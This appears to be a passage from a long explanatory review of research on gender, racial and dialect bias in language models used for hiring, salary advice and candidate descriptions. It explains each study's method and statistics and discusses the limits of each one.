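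These models may have responded to the task and ignored the general association between women and nursing. But the purpose of this audit was much easier to detect than that of the Mexican one. The model saw both nurses together, and on technical tasks it gave both the maximum score about half the time, so the scores could not show a preference in those cases. On technical and relational tasks it always chose Candidate A, so it chose men and women equally often only because their order alternated. The audit also concerned the allocation of nurses who already had jobs, so a hospital that used GPT-4o to screen applicants could still have the problem that Cruz and colleagues found.

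### The wording of the advertisement

Models may respond to details in the job description they are usually given rather than to the occupation's gender balance. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs tend to differ in style and content from those for female-dominated ones. They may differ, for example, in whether they mention competition or night shifts. If models react to such details, two advertisements for the same occupation could produce different biases.

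Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi identified the words in job postings that best predicted whether Llama 3.1 would choose the woman or the man, then tested the predictions on postings they had held back. The words explained nearly half of the variation in the model's probability of choosing the woman. The model was more likely to choose her when a posting mentioned empathy or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. Among computer skills, typing and basic word processing were linked to women and big data to men. The model was also more likely to choose the woman for flexible jobs and the man for jobs with night shifts or frequent travel.

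This is a correlation, and postings that mention night shifts also differ from others in many ways, so removing the phrase might change nothing. The chosen words also matched previously documented gender stereotypes among employers only modestly, which suggests that the model had associations beyond those stereotypes.

About 2% of the Indian postings explicitly requested a man or a woman, and the models mostly followed the request. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 100% when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 55% for Granite to 92% for Ministral. An employer who writes a discriminatory advertisement can therefore get discriminatory screening without giving the model any further instruction.

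An experiment can show more than a correlation because the researcher controls the wording. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, wrote 40 job advertisements with the help of a language model. Some used "agentic" words, which emphasise dominance and achievement, such as "competitive" and "decisive". Others used "communal" words, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small open models then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the advertised job to candidates who differed only in gender.

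Agentic advertisements lowered the ratings for women, and communal ones partly reversed the penalty. The effect size was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means that neither of two sets of scores tends to be higher and 1 means that every score in one set is higher than every score in the other. At 0.31, a score from one set is higher than a score from the other in about 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The effect size measures how consistently the scores differ, not by how many points.

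However, the job titles changed along with the wording. The agentic advertisements were for posts such as regional director, and the communal ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. Kitahara and Yamaguchi defend this as realistic because job type and wording go together in real advertisements. But their main comparison cannot separate a reaction to the word "competitive" from a reaction to the kind of job, so it fits the gender-balance hypothesis about as well as a hypothesis about wording.

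The test for race isolates the effect of wording better because it used 20 pairs of advertisements with identical job titles. One advertisement in each pair invited applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as a "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The second version lowered the scores of Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates for the same job title, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. When the models played job seekers instead of recruiters, the same wording reduced the interest of non-White personas.

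These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts stated the candidate's gender or race. A follow-up test found that this explicit label was the main cause of the bias. The models were also deciding whether to recommend a job to a person, as a job board does, rather than whether to shortlist an applicant. A woman who never sees a job advertisement cannot apply for it, and an audit of the employer's screening would not detect this.

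### How much the pattern explains

Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, and they do explain some of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues found a slight preference for women among applicants for teaching jobs, which the hypothesis predicts because most teachers are women. The hypothesis is also consistent with a near-zero average in a study of a wide range of occupations.

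Other results need something more. A simple way to describe a model's behaviour is to separate its overall tilt from its response to gender balance. If *p* is the share of women in an occupation, then:

gap, women minus men = *α* + *β*(*p* − ½)

The tilt, *α*, is the gap in an evenly balanced occupation. The slope, *β*, is how much the gap changes as the share of women rises. The table shows three invented models with the same slope, 10 points, but different tilts.

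| Model | Tilt | Job with 10% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 90% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Tilt towards women | +6 | +2 | +6 | +10 |
| Tilt towards men | −6 | −10 | −6 | −2 |

The scores in the Bocconi study resemble the first row. Rozado's forced choices look more like the second, because the models chose women more often in all 70 professions, including those that mostly men do. If the models had followed gender balance alone, they would have favored men in male-dominated jobs. Carpentry was the only profession without a significant margin, which is at least consistent with gender balance having some effect alongside a general preference for women. When Rozado had the same models rate one CV at a time, the overall gap was almost zero, much as in the Bocconi scores.

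Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results show most clearly that a model's overall tilt towards one gender is independent of its tendency to sort men and women into different occupations. The six models had very different tilts on identical postings, but all of them still sorted by gender after the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to remove the tilts.

The job mix also probably doesn't explain the conflicting results for GPT-3.5. Both An and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tested a range of entry-level jobs, but the first team found that the model favoured women and the second that it favoured men. The Bocconi project's average also changed. An early abstract on the CV of Elass, one of its researchers, reported that models discriminated against women, whereas the published average is close to zero. The change may reflect different biases in newer models, because Elass (2024) registered the plan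 for the experiment, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, in May 2024, long before most of the published study's six models came out.

The share of women in an occupation also does not explain the conflicting results on race. Models might favour each racial group in the jobs where it is most common, but these experiments did not test that. Even if they did favour groups in this way, it would not explain the penalty for Black men in An and colleagues' data, because the same model scored Black women above all other groups for the same jobs.

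## Pay estimates and written descriptions

The gender a model favours can depend on the question as well as the occupation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. On average, the models rated women as more qualified and hired them 14.46% more often than men with the same résumés, but most offered women less money.

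The researchers used 120 real, anonymised résumés, five from each of 24 fields. They added common male or female names, or gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked each question in a separate request, so a model could not have hired more women because it had suggested lower pay for them. The 14.46% is a relative increase, so a model that hired 50 of 100 men would hire about 57 of 100 women.

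The article appeared in April 2026, but it grew out of Gerszberg's 2024 master's thesis, and its models date from 2023 and early 2024. Of the six models that assessed candidates with male and female names, only GPT-3.5 and the mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 showed a statistically significant hiring difference with a plain prompt. Both also tended to offer women lower pay, so the two patterns can occur in the same model. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 did not offer women less on average.

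In the worst case, women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. This came from Mistral 7B, for consulting jobs, when the prompt gave the candidate's pronouns and included a statement about diversity. The size of this gap is probably partly due to chance, because it was the largest among more than 1,000 possible combinations of model, prompt, cue and field, with only five résumés per field. Across all fields together, the gap was under 3 cents.

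Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question could lead to a biased answer. A question about pay might make them less cautious than a question about hiring, but the experiment did not test that.

### How much of the pay gap comes from the name

Keita and colleagues' November 2026 study found a more consistent pay gap. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once while playing a recruiter under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias, and once while playing a senior HR expert with fairness training. The mean estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The 1.6% gap that the Bocconi researchers found in newer models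 falls within this range.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and an early 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Most are old by now, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

The male and female versions differed in more than the name. The researchers inserted descriptions that matched gender stereotypes, such as "empathetic" and "caring" for women and "decisive" and "strong" for men. They also added a leadership role and a sentence about what colleagues thought of the candidate. No applicant had written any of this. A higher estimate for the male version could therefore be due to the name or to the inserted words.

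To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and crossed the cues. Some versions now had a man's name, title and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and others had the reverse. Let *s*(*M*, *m*) be the salary for a male name with male-coded words and *s*(*F*, *f*) the salary for a female name with female-coded words. The effect of the name, title and pronouns is:

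*H* = ½{[*s*(*M*, *m*) − *s*(*F*, *m*)] + [*s*(*M*, *f*) − *s*(*F*, *f*)]}

Each bracket changes the name and keeps the words fixed. The effect of the words, *D*, does the opposite:

*D* = ½{[*s*(*M*, *m*) − *s*(*M*, *f*)] + [*s*(*F*, *m*) − *s*(*F*, *f*)]}

The two effects add up exactly to the full gap, *s*(*M*, *m*) − *s*(*F*, *f*). Each is an average over both possible swaps, so the result does not depend on which version the researchers relabel. The table gives the effects as percentages of the mean salary for the original female versions. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

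| Model | Role | Name, title and pronouns | Inserted words | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
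| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The inserted words raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. These shares are imprecise because the experiment covered only the White and Black versions of 300 résumés.

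Some of the inserted words describe a person's experience as well as their manner. A male version could include experience as a "board committee chair", while the female list had nothing as senior, and an employer might reasonably pay more for that. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. When both versions contained the phrase "business leader", the male version still had the higher estimate in all ten combinations in the main study, and the difference was significant in six.

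The column for name, title and pronouns is the relevant one for equal treatment, since everything else about the candidate stays the same. The effect was between 1.2% and 2.0% where it was detectable. It was not detectable for GPT-4o-mini in either role.

Race had a less consistent effect on pay. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. Asian versions tended to rank highest, and White and Native American versions lowest. However, the Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions also mentioned another language, which is itself a qualification. In a separate check, four models identified White versions as White in only 8% of their answers and mostly replied that they could not tell. The low ranking of White versions may therefore have little to do with how the models treat people they take to be White.

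### Advice on what to ask for

Gerszberg and colleagues had models set an offer, and Keita and colleagues had them estimate a salary on behalf of a recruiter. Models also advise candidates on what to request, which affects pay only if the candidate follows the advice. Two people with the same record applying for the same post have no obvious reason to ask for different amounts, although a lower target is not always worse advice, because someone who asks for too much may lose the job.

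In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested AI advice in two experiments. In the first, the prompts stated the user's gender, age (35 or 45) and one of three occupations, such as marketing manager. Across 6,000 requests, stating that the user was male added $2,408 to the recommended salary.

The second experiment used names and matching pronouns. Born and colleagues sent 80,000 requests to four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and all four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Without Claude, the average is about $2,500. These models are newer than most of those in the studies by Keita and Gerszberg, so the pay gap persists in newer models.

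The second experiment used only names typical of White Americans, and the prompts concerned English-speaking professionals in the United States.

Small differences in starting salary can grow. If a woman asked for and received a starting salary $2,408 lower than a man's, and both then got 3% annual raises for 30 years, she would earn about $115,000 less in total. This calculation leaves out job changes and employers' counteroffers. Born and colleagues did not test how users respond to the advice.

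The models also recommended different priorities to women and men. In the first experiment, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement appeared in advice to men. In the second, the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. The rankings differed significantly for every term except wellness programmes.

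To check whether this followed a stereotype, the researchers had 500 American adults rate whether each term suited a breadwinner or a caregiver. The ratings matched the models' priorities fairly closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.71.

Born and colleagues argue that even if women want more flexibility than men on average, the models were applying a group average to an individual, because the prompts contained nothing about children or personal preferences. If a lower salary target is likewise only a prediction of what employers pay women, a woman who asks for that amount may help make the prediction come true.

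Advice is also harder to audit than an employer's decisions. An employer can compare its offers to men and women, but a woman cannot see what advice a man with the same record would have received from the model. If the employer pays what each person requests, a paired audit of its decisions would find no bias.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found that the direction of bias can differ between grading and salary advice. They had models judge whether a user's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Wherever the user's sex made a significant difference, the models accepted more answers from women, including wrong ones, though approving a mistake doesn't help the user learn. When the researchers asked for salary advice for jobs in Denver, the models in some cases recommended substantially lower figures for women. Across comparisons by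 sex, ethnicity and migrant status, 111 of 400 pairs of salary recommendations differed significantly.

### Measuring warmth and agency

Recruiters also read letters and summaries, and a model can describe two people differently without giving either a lower score. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) examines this in reference letters. In a letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, ChatGPT praised her interpersonal skills and called her well liked. Its letter for Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university, described him as a natural leader.

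Psychologists distinguish agency, which covers assertiveness, initiative and influence over others, from warmth, which covers kindness, cooperation and concern for others. Wan and colleagues measured both in text by counting words from a list and by training a program to classify whole sentences.

For 120 letters based on little more than a name, age and occupation, they compared how often words from each list appeared. Let *m* be the number of agentic words in letters for men and *M* the number of all the words counted there, with *f* and *F* the same figures for women. Then:

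odds ratio = [*m*/(*M* − *m*)] / [*f*/(*F* − *f*)]

A ratio above 1 means the words are more typical of men's letters. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words and 0.91 for communal (warm) words. If agentic words made up 10% of the words counted for women, a ratio of 1.18 would mean about 11.6% for men. Words about ability were closer to even, at 1.08. These are rough estimates because they come from only 120 letters.

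The main experiment used more than 10,000 letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model. Each prompt included a biography, and the researchers swapped names and genders so that the same career could belong to a man or a woman. For both models, their classifier labeled a larger share of sentences as agentic in letters about men. The test statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming equal numbers of letters about men and women.

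Wan and colleagues also conclude that the men's letters were more formal and more positive. The evidence for this is less consistent, because ChatGPT's difference in formality and Alpaca's difference in positivity would both miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

The models added details that the biographies did not support. In letters about women, these invented sentences were less agentic than the letter as a whole. Similarly, in Howell and colleagues' study, a model given little information invented academic CVs with weaker careers for women.

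The researchers trained the sentence classifier on examples written by ChatGPT, so its measure of agency partly reflects how ChatGPT portrays agency. Human readers might classify some sentences differently.

Keita and colleagues counted adjectives in the short recommendations that their models wrote. A program found each adjective, reduced it to its basic form and looked it up in published word lists. If two of a recommendation's ten adjectives are on the agency list, its agency share is 20%. This method is easy to repeat but ignores context. "Strong" made up about two thirds of the agency adjectives, and the program would count it as agency even in "strong interpersonal skills".

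For every model and role, the female versions had a larger share of warmth adjectives, by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and a smaller share of agency adjectives, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Much of this was repetition, because the researchers had put "caring" into some of the women's profiles and the models used the same kind of language in their recommendations.

In the 300 crossed résumés, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect on only one of 16 measures of warmth and agency, and that effect went against the stereotype. As recruiters, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral gave lower salary estimates to candidates with women's names, but their recommendations did not make these candidates sound detectably more or less warm or assertive, so checking the recommendations alone would have missed the pay gap.

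### Similar jobs, different adjectives

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, found the reverse in GPT-5, which described women and men differently but suggested similar jobs. They wrote 24 profiles of Italian graduates under 35, half women and half men. Each profile gave only basic facts, such as age, a broad field and a junior or senior level. They submitted every profile three times and asked for one suitable job and three adjectives.

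The suggested jobs did not differ significantly by gender. GPT-5 recommended roles in product development, data and research 12 times each to women and men, although five of its six human resources suggestions went to women.

The adjectives differed more between women and men. About 25% of the adjectives for women were relational or emotional, such as "empathetic", compared with 10% of those for men. Words about leadership and influence made up 23% of the men's adjectives and 12% of the women's. Ullasci and colleagues summarise the pattern as women being described as empathetic and men as strategic and analytical.

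The p-value of 0.002 for the difference in adjectives overstates the certainty, because the test treats all 216 adjectives as independent even though each profile supplied nine of them. The sample is also too small to show that GPT-5 gives women and men equal job advice.

Keita and colleagues had far more data on job suggestions and found a small difference. The first job on the list was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions. But the phrases inserted for men included "senior manager", so gender may not explain the difference. The lists for men and women shared few exact titles, but this isn't strong evidence of bias. In a small check on GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two lists from the same prompt.

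In Ullasci and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-5 described an ideal candidate for each of 114 real job advertisements. It made 81 of the candidates men and 33 women. All the candidates for human resources were women, and all those for operations and technical work were men. The prompt forced a choice between "Female" and "Male", which can exaggerate a slight preference. GPT-5 also had no actual applicants to assess, so it might still score a qualified woman fairly.

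### Effects of wording on decisions

A difference in adjectives could change a decision if the next reader relies on the description. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested this with nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. They gave each synthetic résumé eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one about the candidate's fit for the job. The summaries almost never included the name and used no gendered pronouns, so a later reader had to rely almost entirely on the wording.

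On average, the summaries hardly differed between names, but a few differed greatly by the researchers' measures. For one chief executive post, Llama credited the same candidate with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 for agency and the second 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many readers would see a much smaller difference, which is a reason to test models' decisions as well as their wording.

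Nghiem and colleagues therefore had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. Suppose *k* of the eight versions reach a cut-off. There are 28 ways to pair the versions, and the two members of a pair get different decisions in *k*(8 − *k*) of them:

flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*)/28

If seven versions pass and one fails, the flip rate is 7/28, or 25%. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it is zero. The table gives the average flip rates at a cut-off of 6, for summaries written by Gemma.

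| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence about fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Decisions were less stable when the judge read only the sentence about fit. GPT-4o-mini changed its decisions slightly less often with the full summary than with the résumé itself. Gemma changed its decisions more often with the summary, but still less than 5% of the time.

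The wording of the summaries differed arbitrarily between otherwise identical candidates, but no racial or gender group consistently gained or lost from it. Direct ratings of the résumés did show a consistent bias between groups. An audit of group averages would miss the differences in the summaries, although a rejected applicant could still complain that another name would have led to a different result.

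Much of the instability also had little to do with the names, because the model described some résumés inconsistently even when the name stayed the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a different name produced an unusually large change in wording, a rerun with the same name also produced one.

In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, by contrast, male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in every combination of model and role. Each of those profiles combined several phrases that fit the same gender stereotype, whereas the summaries in Nghiem and colleagues' study varied in no consistent direction. Wording is therefore more likely to disadvantage women as a group when a model repeatedly describes them as warm and men as forceful, as ChatGPT did in its 2023 letters. The Bocconi researchers had models score text written by other models and found that the writing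 contributed to the gender gap.

The effect of agentic words can also depend on where they appear. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that agentic words in job advertisements lowered small models' ratings of women. In a candidate's own profile, such words raised salary estimates on average across male and female names.

Human recruiters may respond to wording more strongly than these models did. Wan and colleagues cite studies of human-written letters in which agentic descriptions generally made candidates seem more hireable. Nghiem and colleagues used only models as judges, so their flip rates do not measure how often a recruiter would change a decision after reading the same summaries.

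## Indirect tests and standard benchmarks

A model can rate men's and women's résumés alike and still link science with men. Asking the model directly rarely reveals such a link. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who asks whether men are better at leadership, to which the model may respond by rejecting the premise and warning against gender bias. Post-training encourages such answers, so they are weak evidence of what the model does when gender isn't the topic. Researchers therefore also use indirect tests, in which they give the model some other task and look for a stereotype in the pattern of its answers.

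Indirect tests come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words into categories by pressing one of two keys. People tend to be faster when negative words share a key with a marginalised group, even if they express egalitarian views. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test for language models by measuring which words the models paired together instead of how quickly they responded.

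### Pairing words with groups

In the test for gender and science, the model gets a list of seven sciences and seven humanities subjects in random order and must write one of two words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry. It wrote "boy" after physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology, history and philosophy.

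Let *N*(girl) be the number of subjects paired with "girl" and *N*(girl, humanities) the number of those that are humanities, with matching terms for "boy" and science. Then:

bias = *N*(girl, humanities)/*N*(girl) + *N*(boy, science)/*N*(boy) − 1 = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if it shows no association and −1 if it reverses the stereotype every time. Bai and colleagues say this list shows that GPT-4 is 250% more likely to associate science with boys than with girls, but it assigns five sciences to boys and two to girls, which is 150% more. One list is also weak evidence, because a model that picked seven subjects for girls at random would score at least 0.43 about one time in seven.

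The researchers therefore used many lists and several wordings. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives the average scores. For gender and science, GPT-4 scored 0.68, Claude 3 Opus 0.59 and GPT-3.5 0.28, and the average over all eight models was 0.30. The researchers write that every model showed the stereotype, and all eight averages are above zero, but for the three smallest models the margin of error includes zero.

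The results for race depend heavily on whether the test uses colour words or surnames. When GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after pleasant and unpleasant words, it scored 0.998, practically the maximum, and so did both Claude 3 models. As with ChatGPT's crime stories, these scores may reflect associations with colours more than with people. With surnames instead, GPT-4 scored almost exactly zero, and the eight models averaged −0.03.

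The surname results don't show that the models are free of racial bias either. The examples include Johnson as a Black surname and Miller as a White one, but many Americans of both races have each name, so a model may not have taken them as a sign of race.

### Dividing roles between two people

Bai and colleagues also tested models' decisions. In one task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then assigns each of them one workshop to lead. The score is the share of decisions that fit the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral.

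GPT-4 scored 0.76 on tasks about gender and science, such as suggesting which student should study which subject, and the eight models averaged 0.67. In the hiring task, the model wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate and recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 recommended the candidate with the Black name for the secretarial job in 84% of decisions. Each GPT-4 figure comes from about 50 decisions, so the margin of error is 10 points or more.

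Even so, 84% is a far stronger result than the gaps of a few points in most résumé audits, partly because the test forces a choice, which exaggerates slight preferences. The model also wrote the profiles, so it may have given the Black candidate a weaker record and then reasonably matched that record to the job. The bias would then be in the writing rather than the assessment. This test does not separate these two sources of bias, as the Bocconi researchers did.

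GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Rozado saw a similar contrast between forced choices and separate ratings of CVs.

### Dialect instead of names

Developers can easily check how a model reacts to names, but dialect is a less obvious cue. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. In prompts that never mentioned race, they gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standard American English and had them predict what the speaker was like. In one pair of texts, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in African American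 English and "feel too real" in Standard American English.

According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the researchers compared the probability of each description after the two versions. For an adjective or job title *x*, the comparison can take this form:

association = average of log[*p*(*x* | African American English) / *p*(*x* | Standard American English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. If the dialect makes no difference, the logarithm is zero.

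GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or against non-standard English could explain the results, and report that neither does so adequately. Each of the eight dialect features they examined, such as "ain't" or "finna", evoked the stereotypes on its own.

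The pattern has persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of about 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with short biographies, names had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average.

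Sixteen of the 19 models gave lower ratings for intelligence, which an employer couldn't justify by saying that many jobs require standard written English. That requirement could justify a lower rating for professional tone, where the gap was 77 points.

Törnberg applied dialect features systematically to the texts, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of features strengthened the stereotypes. Few people write a CV with so many dialect features, so the effect on ordinary applications is probably smaller. It is more likely to appear in transcripts of spoken interviews, like those Gaebler and colleagues gave their models.

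*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and they rated the versions in African American dialect less favorably. The gap grew when the models rated both versions together, which supports Bai and colleagues' decision to test relative choices.

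The gap also grew when the prompt named the dialect. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were much more positive when race was explicit, but the two studies asked different questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a tweet included in the prompt.

There is less evidence on the jobs themselves for newer models. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), three models read 15 pairs of sentences and suggested occupations. They suggested musician and construction worker more often for African American English, and teacher, counsellor and journalist more often for the standard version. Musicians don't clearly have lower prestige than teachers, but "musical" is one of the stereotypes of African Americans that Princeton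 students gave in 1933.

### A gap for parental leave

A cue can also correlate with gender without identifying anyone's gender. In *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (2023), Frermann, Njoto and colleagues at the University of Melbourne had ChatGPT rate strong CVs for six occupations from 0 to 100, 30 times each. They varied whether the name was male or female and whether the CV included a gap for parental leave.

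The parental-leave gap lowered the rating in all six occupations, for both fathers and mothers, and the name made no difference. An audit that only swapped names would have found no bias. But women take more parental leave, so the penalty would lower their ratings more on average. A preference for a certificate that fewer women hold can likewise reduce their chances of an interview, even when names make no difference.

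A matching CV with a gap for another reason, such as travel or illness, would help show whether the model penalised parenthood itself or any time away from work. The distinction matters legally and morally, though the parent scores lower in both cases.

The same team analysed 2,000 real CVs and found that women used more verbs that suggest low power, such as "assist" and "learn". As in the Bocconi study, models could infer the writer's gender from the wording alone. Frermann and colleagues conclude that blind screening doesn't work for AI. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that can infer gender doesn't necessarily use it when rating someone.

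### The BBQ benchmark

Developers need a quick test for every new model, and a common choice is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. Each item is a short story about two people from different groups, followed by a multiple-choice question. An item in this style might describe two men, one Black and one White, who both lost their jobs last month. The question would be which man didn't work hard enough to keep his job.

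| Version | What the story adds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Nothing | Can't be determined |
| Unambiguous, against the stereotype | The White man kept missing shifts, and the Black man's factory closed | The White man |
| Unambiguous, with the stereotype | The Black man kept missing shifts, and the White man's factory closed | The Black man |

The ambiguous version tests whether the model relies on a stereotype when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. The unambiguous versions test whether it follows the evidence, both when the evidence supports the stereotype and when it contradicts it. They also expose a model that scores well on ambiguous questions only because it always refuses to answer.

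Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score measures whether the answers lean towards the stereotype. If *n* is the number of answers that name a person and *k* the number of those that fit the stereotype, then for unambiguous questions:

bias score = 2*k*/*n* − 1

A model that answers every question correctly scores 0, because the stereotyped person is the correct answer half the time. For ambiguous questions, the score is the same quantity multiplied by the error rate, 1 − accuracy. If a model correctly answers "can't be determined" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, and eight of its ten errors fit the stereotype, its bias score is (2 × 8/10 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.06.

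Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly, so its bias score could not have exceeded 0.02 even if all its errors had fitted the stereotype. But the same model gave the lower-status job to the Black candidate in 84% of the decisions in their study.

These results are compatible because BBQ rewards a model for declining to judge, whereas a recruiter who asks for a score or a shortlist will seldom accept "can't be determined". Résumés also fall between BBQ's two kinds of question. They contain a lot of evidence, but rarely enough to settle who would do the job better, so a small bias can decide a close case.

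BBQ also can't rule out small hiring gaps. Its stories usually name the group, so a good score doesn't show how a model responds to indirect cues such as dialect or a career break. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still score Black men 0.3 points below White men, the gap An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. A near-perfect score shows that a model rarely guesses from a stereotype when it can say it doesn't know. It can't replace an audit of résumé decisions, though a poor score would be a warning.

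### Stereotypes about invented groups

All these tests measure existing stereotypes. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models form new ones. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills one job in each of 40 rounds, choosing among four candidates from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible, and it is told immediately whether each hire succeeded.

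Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this. The jobs fall into four types according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them, such as high on both (doctor) or low on both (janitor).

To measure segregation, the researchers calculated how evenly each group was spread over the four types. If *p* is the share of a group's jobs that belong to one type, then:

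segregation = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*)

The sum runs over the four job types. A group spread evenly over all four contributes 2 to the average, a group split equally between two contributes 1, and a group confined to one contributes 0. The index is therefore 0 with no segregation and 2 when every group has only one type of job.

| Who made the hires | Segregation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
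| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, too few to spread perfectly evenly. The models sorted groups much more than people did. Which groups got which jobs also changed between runs, so the models were mostly reacting to early successes and failures rather than anything in the invented names. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) describes a similar result in a simulated workplace, where AI agents developed stereotypes after starting from neutral conditions.

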